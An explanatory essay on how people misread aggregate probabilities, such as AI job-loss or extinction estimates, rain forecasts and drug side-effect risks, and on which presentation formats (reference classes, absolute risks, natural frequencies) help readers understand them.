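# How the public misreads aggregate probabilities about AI's effects, and how to present them

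## What an aggregate probability says about one person

An aggregate probability is a percentage that describes a whole population, a class of cases or a pooled set of opinions, rather than one person. Examples include an unemployment rate and the share of patients who get a side effect from a drug. Many of the best-known numbers about artificial intelligence are aggregate probabilities, such as the estimate that 47% of US jobs are at risk of automation, or a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction. People who see such a number usually want to know what will happen to them, and they often read it as a prediction about themselves. Statisticians, psychologists and philosophers were studying the gap between aggregate numbers and individual outcomes long before anyone published AI forecasts, mostly using rain, disease and parole as examples.

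### Three statements with the same 10%

Imagine a country with 1,000 workers, and three things someone might tell them:

- AI will eliminate 10% of jobs.
- Each job has a 10% chance of going.
- An expert puts 10% on an AI disaster that would cost everyone their job.

In a country with 1,000 jobs, a 10% figure for AI job losses can describe three different situations, each with an average loss of 100 jobs. If AI eliminates 10% of jobs, 100 people lose theirs, and the only uncertainty is which 100. If each job has an independent 10% chance of being eliminated, the total is uncertain too, but about 95% of the time it falls between 81 and 119. If an expert correctly puts the chance that AI eliminates every job at 10%, and the chance that it eliminates none at 90%, the total is either 0 or 1,000.

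A worker who knows nothing else might bet on losing her job at the same odds in all three countries, which is probably why the statements are so easy to confuse. But she should not prepare the same way in all three. When about 100 people lose their jobs, the other 900 can pay into a fund that supports them. Such a fund is no use in the expert's disaster, because everyone would need it at once and nobody would be left to pay in. The statement "each job has a 10% chance" is not enough to identify which country it describes, because it doesn't specify whether the jobs would be lost together or independently.

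The expert's 10% is also a different kind of number from a share of jobs. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) sorts theories of probability by whether they attach a probability to a group or to an individual case. The simplest group probability is a proportion, such as the number of smokers in a set of people divided by the size of the set. A credence is a person's degree of belief that something will happen, and it applies to an individual case. Credences are usually given meaning through bets. Someone with a 10% credence in a disaster would pay up to $10 for a ticket that returns $100 if the disaster happens, assuming they could collect. Two experts who know different things can hold different credences without either having miscounted.

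Many published figures are the output of a model, a formula that turns data and assumptions into a percentage, rather than counts or credences. "AI will eliminate 10% of jobs" sounds like a count, but nobody can count jobs that have not yet been lost, so the figure must come from a model or somebody's judgment. Some figures are hard to classify. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to a survey question about human extinction or similar disempowerment. Those answers are not a count of catastrophes, and whether they are credences is debatable.

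### One person, many reference classes

A reference class is the set of cases that a percentage counts, such as patients taking a drug or days with weather like today's. A single-event probability is a chance stated for one event without naming a reference class. The usual example is "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow." Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) argue in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* that people who hear such a probability supply their own reference class, which is often not the one the forecaster had in mind.

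Naming the class removes that confusion and exposes another difficulty. Suppose the national figure is correct, and within five years AI does eliminate 100 of the 1,000 jobs. Here is one way the losses could fall, with invented numbers:

| Occupation | Workers | Jobs lost | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry clerks | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Care workers | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Everyone else | 400 | 50 | 12.5% |
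| Whole country | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The 10% is an accurate average of the three rates, weighted by how many people work in each group, but it is not the rate for any occupation in the table. A care worker who takes it as her own chance overestimates her risk by a factor of five, and a clerk who does so greatly underestimates his.

The rate of job loss that applies to the clerk depends on which group she is counted in. Among clerks it is 40%. Suppose she works at a hospital where one of the 50 staff will lose a job. Among the hospital's staff the rate is 2%, and her age group will have a third rate. She can't settle the matter by choosing the narrowest group, because neither "clerks" nor "staff of this hospital" contains the other. She could look only at clerks in this hospital, but there may be just three of them, which is too few to give a useful rate.

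Official monthly statistics also place one person in several groups with different rates. In August 2026 the US unemployment rate was 4.1%, according to the government figures in Hunt Scanlon's *U.S. Adds 162,000 Jobs in August* (2026). The rate was 14.1% for teenagers, 3.5% for adult women and 6.0% for Black workers. A 40-year-old Black woman belongs to both the group with a 3.5% rate and the group with a 6.0% rate.

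Philosophers call this the reference class problem: one event belongs to several classes, and its probability changes with the class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Hájek (2007) argues that it affects versions of all the main theories of probability, including those that treat probability as degree of belief. Many had treated it as a defect only of the theory that defines probability as frequency. Hájek separates two questions. The first is which number is the true probability, and he thinks this question goes away once we treat every probability as conditional. The clerk's chance is 40% *given that she is a clerk* and 2% *given that she works at this hospital*, and these do not contradict each other. The second is which number she should use when she decides whether to retrain, and Hájek concedes that this question remains.

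*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) treats probabilities as predictions that models make, and argues that the reference class problem is not a problem, because different methods can be accurate over different sets of cases. That seems right about the numbers, but the clerk can't use it to decide what to do.

Dawid considers whether more detail about a person would help, using the example of Sam, whose life insurer wants to know the risk that he dies within 12 months. The insurer can match Sam with people of his age and sex, then with those who also smoke as he does, then with those who also exercise as he does. Each added trait shrinks the group, until only Sam is left. Dawid sees little evidence that the death rate would settle on a stable value as the group shrinks.

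Medical risk models give some idea of how large the differences can be. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019), Pate, Emsley and colleagues rebuilt a formula that British doctors use to estimate a patient's chance of heart disease or stroke within ten years. They then made versions that included more facts about each patient, as well as region and calendar year. Among women with a risk of 9 to 10% in the original version, the middle 95% had risks from 4.4% to 16.3% in the fullest version. For men, the range was 4.6% to 15.8%. The versions performed about equally well on the standard measures over the whole population. Doctors in England consider prescribing a statin when a patient's risk reaches 10%, and the team estimated that the choice of version could change the eligibility of 3.8 million people.

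Group rates can still be useful for individuals. Dawid's condition for applying a group rate to one member is that you know nothing relevant that sets that member apart from the others. A stranger who draws the clerk's name at random from a list of all 1,000 workers meets this condition and should say 10%, but the clerk does not, because she knows what her own work involves.

### Understanding a figure and checking it

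Comprehension means understanding what a figure claims. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A reader who takes "10% of jobs will go within five years" to mean 100 jobs in every 1,000 has understood it, even if 300 go. A care worker who thinks the 10% refers to her working hours, and ignores it because she distrusts all such numbers, has misunderstood it but may still have a realistic view of her own job. Better wording can improve comprehension, but it can't make a forecast more accurate. If a survey finds that workers' expectations differ from an expert's number, that isn't enough to show that they misread it, since they may have understood the expert and disagreed.

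Checking calibration requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, about 40% of the days given a 40% chance, and so on. Forecasters of very different skill can pass this test. Dawid imagines a place where wet and dry days strictly alternate. A forecaster who ignores the weather and announces 50% every evening passes, and so does one who always says 0% or 100% and is always right. Only a check on a subset of days, such as the odd-numbered ones, distinguishes the two. Even Dawid's strictest version of the test, which runs over an endless series of cases, would let a forecaster change the numbers for any handful of people and still pass. Good calibration therefore supports trusting a method over many cases, but it does not establish one person's risk.

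Judging a forecaster's probabilities also takes many forecasts. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) estimated how long it would take to recognise a good election forecaster under optimistic assumptions. A forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who flips a coin. Distinguishing the best possible forecaster, who is right 89% of the time, from one who is right 85% of the time would take 2,588 years. Results from the fifty states add less evidence than fifty independent results would, because forecasting errors in different states tend to go the same way in the same year.

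An event that can happen only once gives at most one result to check a forecast against. If an expert gives the event a 10% chance, either outcome is consistent with that forecast, though the event is more likely not to happen. If the forecast is about human extinction and extinction happens, nobody will be left to check it.

One option is to trust people who have forecast other things well. Dawid allows "some limited confidence" in a forecaster's number for one prisoner's risk of violence if that forecaster's numbers for many other people have held up. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a track record on anything resembling extinction by AI, and that track records reveal very little about small risks in any case. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one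 never goes below 1% and so would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher. That is a strong reason to doubt that anyone can verify such a number, but people can still understand one, because "I would bet at nine to one against" is a clear statement even when nobody can ever score it.

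### Five things to know about any such figure

A reader needs five pieces of information to understand what a percentage means for the world or for herself, and headlines often leave out three or four of them.

1. The event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts the chance that one interaction with an AI system causes harm with the chance that some interaction does so during a year. If the chance is one in a million per interaction, and people have a million independent interactions in the year, the yearly chance is about 63%.

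2. The reference class, if there is one. For an event without precedent the choice of class is largely guesswork. Freitas Groff (2023) tried various classes for human extinction caused by AI by 2070 and got starting estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

3. The time horizon, the period within which the event would have to happen. A 10% chance every year adds up to 65% over ten years, while 10% over the whole ten years is only about 1% a year.

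4. The condition. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated scenario comes true. Suppose 40% of jobs go if AI reaches some level of ability, none go otherwise, and the chance of reaching it is 25%. The overall expectation is then 10%, but "40% of jobs" makes the better headline.

5. Whether the number is a count, a model output or a credence. "P(doom)", the slang term for someone's probability that AI brings catastrophe, is a credence, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it.

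Dawid gives a medical example in which some of these were lost. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* that she had chosen a preventive double mastectomy because she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene and her doctors had estimated "an 87 percent risk of breast cancer". Dawid traces the figure to the website of a testing company, Myriad Genetics, which put the risk at "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Jolie's sentence kept the event and the number but left out the age limit and "up to", and it turned a rate for a group of carriers into one woman's risk. Neither version includes the condition, which was presumably that the woman does not have the operation.

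## What people take a 30% chance of rain to mean

Americans have heard percentages in their weather forecasts since 1965, so they have probably had more practice with the chance of rain than with any other probability. The US National Weather Service defines the figure as the chance that measurable rain falls at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. In NPR's *Confusion with a chance of clarity* (2014), Eli Jacks of the Weather Service explained that "measurable" means at least a hundredth of an inch. In the same piece, *Washington Post* meteorologist Jason Samenow used a reference class to explain the figure, saying that a 20% chance means measurable rain falls in two of every ten weather situations like this one.

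### The survey in five cities

In autumn 2002 Gigerenzer and colleagues approached people in public places in five cities and paid them to answer a few questions. They asked each person to imagine the forecast "There is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" and to choose the best and the worst of three explanations:

- It will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region.
- It will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time.
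- It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

Meteorologists intend the "days" explanation. The survey had 750 respondents, and the cities differed in how long their residents had been hearing such forecasts.

| City | People asked | Rain probabilities in the mass media | Favourite explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | Days |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | Time |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | Time |
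| Milan | 203 | Only on the internet | Time |
| Athens | 108 | None | Time |

About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose "days" and about a quarter chose "time". In the European cities, only a fifth to a third chose "days", and it was the explanation people there most often rejected as the worst, with one person in Milan calling it "most absurd".

On the "time" and "region" readings, rain is certain and only when or where it will fall is unknown. If a 30% forecast covers ten hours and a region with ten towns, the "time" reading means it will rain for three of the hours, and the "region" reading means three of the towns will get rain. But on the "days" reading, seven out of ten days like tomorrow have no measurable rain. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that people who want to know where, when and how much it will rain may not naturally think of a set of similar days.

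The researchers had expected the "days" reading to be more common in cities with more years of exposure to rain probabilities, but only New York fitted that pattern. They also calculated the share of each person's life spent with rain probabilities in the media, from 0 for everyone in Athens and Milan to 1 for, say, a New Yorker born after 1965. That share had a correlation of 0.2 with choosing "days", which accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's choices. Even this correlation may be partly due to New York, where people had long exposure and might have chosen "days" for some other reason.

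When people explained the forecast in their own words, many just repeated the number. Several in New York and Berlin thought it meant "3 out of 10 meteorologists believe it will rain". A woman in Berlin imagined 100 clouds, 30 of them black. A young woman in Athens, where the media gave no rain probabilities, came close to the intended meaning: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow."

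Some of the confusion came from forecasters and the press. The Dutch weather institute's website explained 10–30% as rain "almost nowhere" and 30–70% as rain "in some places", so people there could have learned the "region" reading from an official source. In Berlin, a daily newspaper printed the probability on a dial and never explained it. An Italian meteorologist told the researchers that journalists there turned percentages into "it will rain" or "it will not rain".

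### Whether the misreading changes what people do

Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked at what probability of rain people would take an umbrella on an errand involving about an hour's walk. The average answer was 55.9% among people who chose "days", 53.5% among those who chose "time" and 50.6% among those who chose "region". People who thought rain was certain were more willing to take an umbrella, as one would expect, but the differences are small. The average for "days" was 0.25 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) above that for "region" and 0.11 above that for "time".

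The different readings might lead to similar choices here because, for a short walk, the wrong ones give roughly the right probability. If it will rain for 30% of tomorrow and you don't know when, the chance of rain at any one moment is 30%. If it will rain on 30% of the region and you don't know where, your street has a 30% chance.

These misreadings do more harm when someone needs a whole day or a whole region to stay dry. *Not as gloomy as we thought*, a 2018 paper by the psychologists Juanchich and Sirota, gives the example of a farmer who takes a 20% chance to mean that it will certainly rain, puts off the harvest and loses part of the crop. If the organiser of an all-day outdoor wedding took the percentage to be the share of the day with rain, they would hire a marquee at any figure above zero.

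The stakes seem to affect the probability at which people act more than their interpretation of the forecast does. Peachey, Schultz and colleagues (2012), in *How Forecasts Expressing Uncertainty are Perceived by UK Students*, asked 92 Manchester students when they would act on a forecast. The most common threshold for moving a picnic indoors was a 60% chance of rain. When the forecast was for a temperature of 40°C that would put elderly people at risk, most students would prepare at a chance between 10% and 50%. Answers to both questions varied widely, so two people who understand a forecast the same way may still act on it differently.

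### The event or the reference class

More than twenty years before the five-city survey, some American meteorologists wanted to drop percentages from public forecasts because people misunderstood them. In *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) pointed out that the studies behind this complaint had not distinguished misunderstanding the percentage from misunderstanding the event it refers to. Removing the percentage would not help if people misunderstood the event.

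In one study, 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, mostly students recruited through an advertisement in a campus newspaper, completed a questionnaire. Asked what a 30% forecast meant, 39% chose the official meaning, a 30% chance of rain at any one point ("for example, at your house"), while 56% chose a 30% chance of rain *somewhere* in the forecast area.

The chance of rain somewhere in an area can be much higher than the chance at any one point. Suppose an area has ten towns, each with an independent 30% chance of rain. The chance that at least one town gets wet is then about 97%. Real showers are not independent from town to town, so the true figure would be lower, but still at least 30%. Someone who takes "30%" to mean the chance of rain somewhere in the area will tend to underestimate the chance of rain at home. The "time" and "region" readings err the other way, because they imply that rain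 is certain somewhere.

People understood forecasts in words no better. When the forecast was "precipitation is likely today", 28% chose the meaning that referred to a single point, and the difference from 39% was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the sample said a number would be more useful to them than the alternatives, which included words such as "likely".

When asked what an 80% forecast means, 90% chose the right answer. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it sounds, because for about half the sample the right answer, "There is an 80% chance of precipitation", only repeated the question. The others had to recognise that 80% means a 20% chance of no precipitation, and 87% of them did. On a harder question about a 20% forecast, 65% correctly chose odds of 8 to 2 against rain, while 21% thought it would rain on *exactly* two of ten such occasions. Most people in this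 small group understood the percentage, though not all of them realised that it gives only an approximate frequency over ten days.

Gigerenzer and colleagues agreed that percentages themselves were not the problem, but they thought the reference class was missing. This reflects a disagreement about what the forecast is. Murphy and his co-author Robert Winkler had earlier explained a 30% forecast as meaning that the forecaster would be equally happy with three dollars for certain or ten dollars if it rains. On that account, the forecast is only about tomorrow, so there is no class of days to name. Gigerenzer and colleagues replied that anyone who checks a forecaster's accuracy has to count over many days, so the public should hear about those days too.

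The two surveys cannot settle this because they offered different answer choices. Murphy and colleagues offered no "days" option in their question about the event, and Gigerenzer and colleagues offered no choice between a point and an area. Only about 3% of the Eugene sample chose the "time" reading, and about 3% chose the "region" reading, though both were popular in Europe. Students may differ from the general public, and the more popular answers in Eugene were also longer and more carefully explained.

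Experts also disagree about which reading is right. According to Juanchich and Sirota's *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018), the British Met Office runs many computer simulations of tomorrow's weather from slightly different starting points and bases the probability mainly on the share in which rain falls *anywhere* in the area. That is close to the answer that Murphy and colleagues marked wrong. Juanchich and Sirota note that the US Weather Service also considers how much of the area the rain would cover. If a forecaster is certain of rain but expects it to reach only 30% of the area, the official figure is 30%, and the "region" reading is correct that day.

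### Attempts to repair the forecast

Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed adding a few words to the forecast to explain that at least a trace of rain follows on 3 of every 10 occasions when meteorologists make this prediction, and that the percentage does not refer to how long, where or how much it will rain. They did not test the wording.

In *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, Juanchich and Sirota (2016) ran two studies with 1,337 people in Britain and the United States to test whether naming the reference class helped people understand rain forecasts. Most participants misread the ordinary forecast. Naming the reference class helped only when the forecast also made clear which area it covered. This suggests that both sides of the older argument had found part of the problem, and that a good forecast should state both the area and the reference class.

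The same studies found that people did no better when forecasts used words such as "likely" instead of percentages, which agrees with what Murphy and colleagues had found in Eugene. Words might have helped because they do not suggest a share of anything, whereas a percentage can describe a share of many things, including hours and square kilometres.

Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues tried another remedy, stating the chance that it will *not* rain. According to the University of Washington, they ran three experiments, published in 2009, with more than 450 college students from the Pacific Northwest. In the first, each student saw a low or high chance of rain with a cloud icon, a pie chart or a bar graph. The students then answered two questions about how much of the time it would rain and over how much of the region. The right answer to both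 was "can't tell from this forecast", and only 43% got both right. Those who answered wrongly were more likely to say they would carry an umbrella or wear a hooded jacket. In the second experiment, students answered in their own words and did about as well.

The third experiment compared the usual chance of rain with two other forecasts, one that added the chance of no rain and one that added a pie chart. Overall, 52% of the students knew that the forecast did not give a duration or an area. Adding the chance of no rain significantly reduced the odds of a mistake. Juanchich and Sirota put the share of correct answers at about 64% among the 33 students who saw this wording. With so few people, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The wording is easy to add, and it might work because a listener who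 hears "30% chance of rain and 70% chance of no rain" can't easily conclude that rain is certain.

Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call the mistake a "deterministic construal error", in which the reader takes a statement about uncertainty for a statement about a definite quantity. They suggest that people do this because one outcome is easier to think about than several, often without noticing that another reading exists.

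Pictures can make people more likely to misread a forecast. In an earlier study, the same two researchers drew a bracket around a forecast temperature to show the range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual value. A key explained each number, but 36% of people took the top of the bracket for the day's high and the bottom for the night's low. Dashed lines and blurred ends did not help. When the researchers gave the same information in text instead, 94% correctly identified the forecast high and low. Peachey and colleagues mention that icons have also misled people in rain forecasts. Pie charts with one quarter filled with raindrops led people to think it would rain over a quarter of the area or for a quarter of the time.

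### How much the questionnaire matters

The wording of the questions may partly explain some of these low scores. Juanchich and Sirota suspected that people avoided "30% of the days like tomorrow" because the phrase is awkward. For *Not as gloomy as we thought*, they asked 92 Americans to rate five explanations of a rain forecast. Respondents rated the "days" explanation lowest for ease of understanding, usefulness and correctness, and about a third rated it absolutely incomprehensible.

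Juanchich and Sirota then gave 114 other Americans a version of the five-city question whose new correct answer was that rain will fall "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". Among people who chose one of the explanations offered, 67% chose the right one, against 53% in an earlier sample that saw the "days" wording. They report the effect size as Cramér's *V* of 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test statistic and sample sizes imply about 0.12, a small effect. The comparison also uses two separate surveys, so participants were not randomly assigned to a wording.

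In a pilot study with 121 people, 29% thought the wording of the new answer referred to a number of forecasters. The survey did not offer "30% of the meteorologists" as a separate choice, so some people may have chosen the right answer because they misread it.

Another question in the survey avoided this difficulty by asking what was certain. Here 73% recognised that it might not rain at all, while about 25% thought rain was certain and only the place or time was in doubt. This is probably the best evidence that most people, or at least most of these rather young and well-educated internet users, understand the practical point of a rain forecast even when they can't define it. Peachey and colleagues learned less by asking students to explain the forecast in their own words. Only 4% gave something like the "days" reading, and 66% restated the forecast without showing what they took it to mean.

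### What the reviews recommend

Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020) reviewed 327 studies for the US weather agency in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*. They found that people given a probability usually make better decisions, trust the forecast more or understand it better than people given a single definite prediction. Neither percentages nor frequencies such as "1 in 10" worked consistently better. The team recommends using percentages where possible, putting a number beside any word such as "likely", and stating the reference class. Their example gives a 2% chance of tornadoes in Oklahoma City and adds that a tornado comes within 25 miles of the reader on one in 50 days with similar weather. The example states both the reference class and the area, the combination that Juanchich and Sirota found to work in 2016.

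The advice to name the reference class rests on less evidence than the size of the review suggests. Ripberger and colleagues cite two model studies for it. The five-city survey did not test a new wording, and *Not as gloomy as we thought* changed the answers in the questionnaire but not the forecast. The 2016 experiments tested the advice more directly and found a benefit under only one condition.

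British forecasters have also had to defend percentages against a complaint about jargon. In 2011 the Plain English Campaign gave the Met Office a mocking award for its "probabilities of precipitation". Mylne (2023) opens *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, a Met Office report, by questioning the common claim that people don't understand probabilities. The research on rain mostly supports that doubt, if the forecaster makes clear what the probability refers to.

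### Daily results

Weather forecasters can also check whether their probabilities match how often it rains. The American Meteorological Society's *Enhancing Weather Information with Probability Forecasts* calls good calibration "highly desirable" in any probability forecast. When *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* appeared in 1984, meteorologists had already been trying to quantify their uncertainty for more than 75 years. A town with one rain forecast a day since 1965 has had more than 20,000 of them, and nearly every one had a result within a day or so. If it rained on half of the days given a 30% chance, the forecasters could see the error and correct it.

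People who forecast the effects of AI have nothing comparable. A forecast that AI will eliminate a tenth of all jobs within ten years can be checked only once, ten years later, and by then both the technology and the forecaster's methods will have changed.

Daily results seem to improve the public's understanding less than they improve forecasters' accuracy, given the weak effect of lifelong exposure in the five cities. Active use may teach people more. In one experiment that Joslyn and Savelli describe, people misread the temperature bracket less often after they had used it once to answer questions, but hearing the explanation read aloud beforehand did not help. People can practise this way with tomorrow's weather, but they have little opportunity to do so with a forecast about jobs in 2036.

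## Medical risks and the formats tested on patients

A psychiatrist who prescribed the antidepressant Prozac used to warn patients of a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem, for example impotence or a lack of interest in sex. Many became anxious. The psychiatrist later told patients instead that of every 10 people who take Prozac, three to five have a sexual problem. Patients seemed more at ease, and the psychiatrist then learned that many had taken the old warning to mean that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. Gigerenzer and colleagues tell this story in their paper on rain forecasts, and they blame a missing reference class for the misreading of both the forecasts and the Prozac warning.

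Suppose 100 patients take the drug, each has sex 50 times in a year, and the true figure is 30%. The psychiatrist means that 30 patients will have a problem and 70 will have none. The patients think that all 100 will have a problem, on about 15 occasions each. They take a possible side effect to be certain, just as people who think "30%" means 30% of the day take rain to be certain. The mistake could matter more here, because a patient who feels sure of having problems may refuse a drug that would have caused none.

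The new wording replaced a percentage with a count and named the group that the count describes. "Of my patients who take Prozac, 30–50% have a sexual problem" would have made only the second change, and might have worked as well. One doctor's experience with no comparison group can't show which change mattered, but researchers have since tested many such changes separately.

### A doubled risk of blood clots

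In October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots compared with older pills. The studies behind the warning had found about one clot a year in every 7,000 women on the older pills and about two in every 7,000 on the newer ones.

Absolute risk is the chance itself, here 2 in 7,000. Relative risk is that chance divided by another, here the 1 in 7,000 chance on the older pills, which gives 2. Relative risk doesn't show how large the original risk was. Doubling meant one more woman with clots in every 7,000 here, but it would have meant 1,000 more if 1,000 of every 7,000 women on the older pills had had clots.

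The same finding can take at least six forms, all of them accurate:

| Format | Yearly clot risk on the newer pills, compared with the older ones |
|---|---|
| Relative risk | Twice as high, or 100% higher |
| Absolute risks | 2 in 7,000 instead of 1 in 7,000 |
| Absolute difference | 1 more woman in every 7,000 |
| Percentages | About 0.029% instead of 0.014% |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 3,500 instead of 1 in 7,000 |
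| Positive framing | 6,998 of every 7,000 women have no clot, instead of 6,999 |

The public heard the first, and many women stopped taking the pill. England and Wales had an estimated 13,000 more abortions in the following year, along with a similar number of extra births. The estimate comes from comparing the periods before and after the warning, so it can't fully separate the warning's effect from other changes at the time. Pregnancy raises the risk of clots more than the newer pills did, so a woman who gave up contraception and became pregnant increased the risk she was trying to avoid.

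The relative risk gave a woman choosing between two pills that suited her equally well a reason to take the older one. It was a poor guide for a woman deciding whether to use the pill at all, because that decision depends on the absolute risk and the risks of the alternatives.

### Trials of relative and absolute risk

*Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, by Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011), was for years the standard summary of experiments on such wording. It was published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and covered 35 studies of health professionals and the public. People judged a treatment's benefit to be larger when it was presented as a relative reduction in risk rather than an absolute one, by 0.41 standard deviations, and found it more persuasive, by 0.66 standard deviations. They understood the two formats about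 equally well, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. They understood the "number needed to treat", which is how many patients must take a drug for one of them to benefit, less well than either reduction.

A larger project, Making Numbers Meaningful, published its reviews in 2025. The reviewers found 316 articles, published up to 2020, on communicating health probabilities to patients and the public. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) explains that the team split each experiment into "findings", one for each pair of formats compared on each outcome. An experiment with three formats and three outcomes produces nine findings, so many findings can come from a few experiments. The team graded the evidence behind each conclusion as strong, moderate, weak or insufficient.

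The evidence that relative risks influence people is strong. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 findings on what people said they would do after reading about a treatment or a risk factor. In 14 of them, people's intentions were stronger after reading a relative reduction, such as "cuts your risk by half", than after reading the two absolute risks, such as "cuts your risk from 10% to 5%", or the difference between them.

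Which format people understand better depends on the question. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found weak evidence that people calculate an absolute difference more accurately from both percentages than from a relative reduction, but pick the more effective of two drugs more easily from relative reductions. The second finding seems reasonable, since a reader who only has to rank two drugs for the same disease can see that a 50% reduction is larger than a 25% reduction without knowing the starting risk.

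The wording of absolute risks can also change how people feel about them. Benda and colleagues describe two experiments in which people worried less about side effects when they read the starting risk and the increase (10 out of 100 and "3 more people out of 100") than when they read the two totals (10 out of 100 and 13 out of 100). Someone who reads only the totals may react to the whole 13, although 10 of those people would have had the problem anyway.

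### Percentages, counts and test results

A natural frequency is a count of cases out of a stated whole, such as "3 of every 10 patients". Advice on communicating risk often recommends natural frequencies over percentages. The Cochrane review found that people understood natural frequencies better by 0.69 standard deviations, though the advantage depends largely on what the reader has to do with the number.

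Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, reserve the term for a set of counts that all come from the same group of people and that a reader needs to combine a test result with a base rate (the share of people who have the disease). They say this narrower use clears up some apparent contradictions in the evidence.

Here is a problem of that kind, with invented numbers. A disease affects 1% of the people screened. The test is positive for 90% of those who have the disease and for 9% of those who don't. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

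With percentages, the answer requires Bayes' theorem:

(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

With natural frequencies, finding the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease takes one addition and one division. Of 1,000 people screened, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 also test positive. So about 98 people test positive, and 9 of them, or about 9%, have the disease.

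The second version is easier because its counts already include the base rate. The 9 and the 89 come from the same 1,000 people, so the reader can add them. Writing "90 of every 100 people with the disease test positive, and so do 9 of every 100 without it" also replaces percentages with counts, but those counts come from two separate groups. Adding 90 and 9 gives a meaningless total, and the reader still has to account for the 1% base rate.

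In a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs (2017), 4% of people solved such problems with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies, so most people still failed. Weber, Binder and Krauss studied why, and found that many people turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating. Their article appears in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, edited by Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues (2019).

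The experiments Ancker and colleagues collected gave mixed results, however, on whether counts are better than percentages for presenting a single chance, such as the risk of a side effect. Woloshin and Schwartz found that people answered questions about a table of drug effects better when it used percentages than when it used counts such as "20 in 1,000". Another team found slightly better recall with counts, a third found the reverse, and a fourth found no difference. Ancker and colleagues call the evidence insufficient.

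The two formats also seem to make a risk look equally large. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports five findings from direct comparisons of the two, none of which showed a significant difference. So if the psychiatrist's new wording helped, naming the group probably mattered more than switching to a count.

Counts have one well-supported advantage outside the testing problem, which is easier arithmetic. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that people work out the effect of a treatment more accurately from "25 in 100 falls to 5 in 100" than from "25% falls to 5%" or "1 in 4 falls to 1 in 20". The reviewers add that it is better not to make readers calculate at all, and a writer can avoid this by stating the difference.

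### "1 in X"

Doctors often give a risk as "1 in 200", perhaps because it brings to mind one person in a crowd. *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, 2011) compared this format with equivalent rates in seven experiments. People judged 1 in 200 to be bigger and more alarming than the same risk written as 5 in 1,000.

Later experiments mostly confirmed the effect but reduced its estimated size. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014) ran five replications for *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, and three of the five found no significant difference. When they pooled their results with the earlier ones, for a total of 1,131 people, the effect was 0.42 standard deviations. Ancker and colleagues count 16 findings with the effect and six without it, and rate the evidence as strong.

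Nobody has a good explanation for the bias. One idea is that "1 in 50" makes people picture a particular person and feel for them. Savadori (2025) tested several versions of this idea and reports that the bias did not depend on how much empathy the format evoked, whether the disease affected people of the reader's own age, or how easily readers could think of examples.

The "1 in X" format also makes risks harder to compare, though the evidence for this is weak. A risk of 1 in 250 is smaller than a risk of 1 in 100, but it contains the larger number. Writing them as "4 in 1,000" and "10 in 1,000" avoids the problem because only the first number changes. A doctor describing several side effects can therefore use the same denominator for all of them.

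### Deaths and survivors

A probability can be described as the chance that an event will happen or the chance that it won't, and people respond differently to the two descriptions. In a well-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The same choice can be described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first programme. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that people take the gamble more often when they read about deaths.

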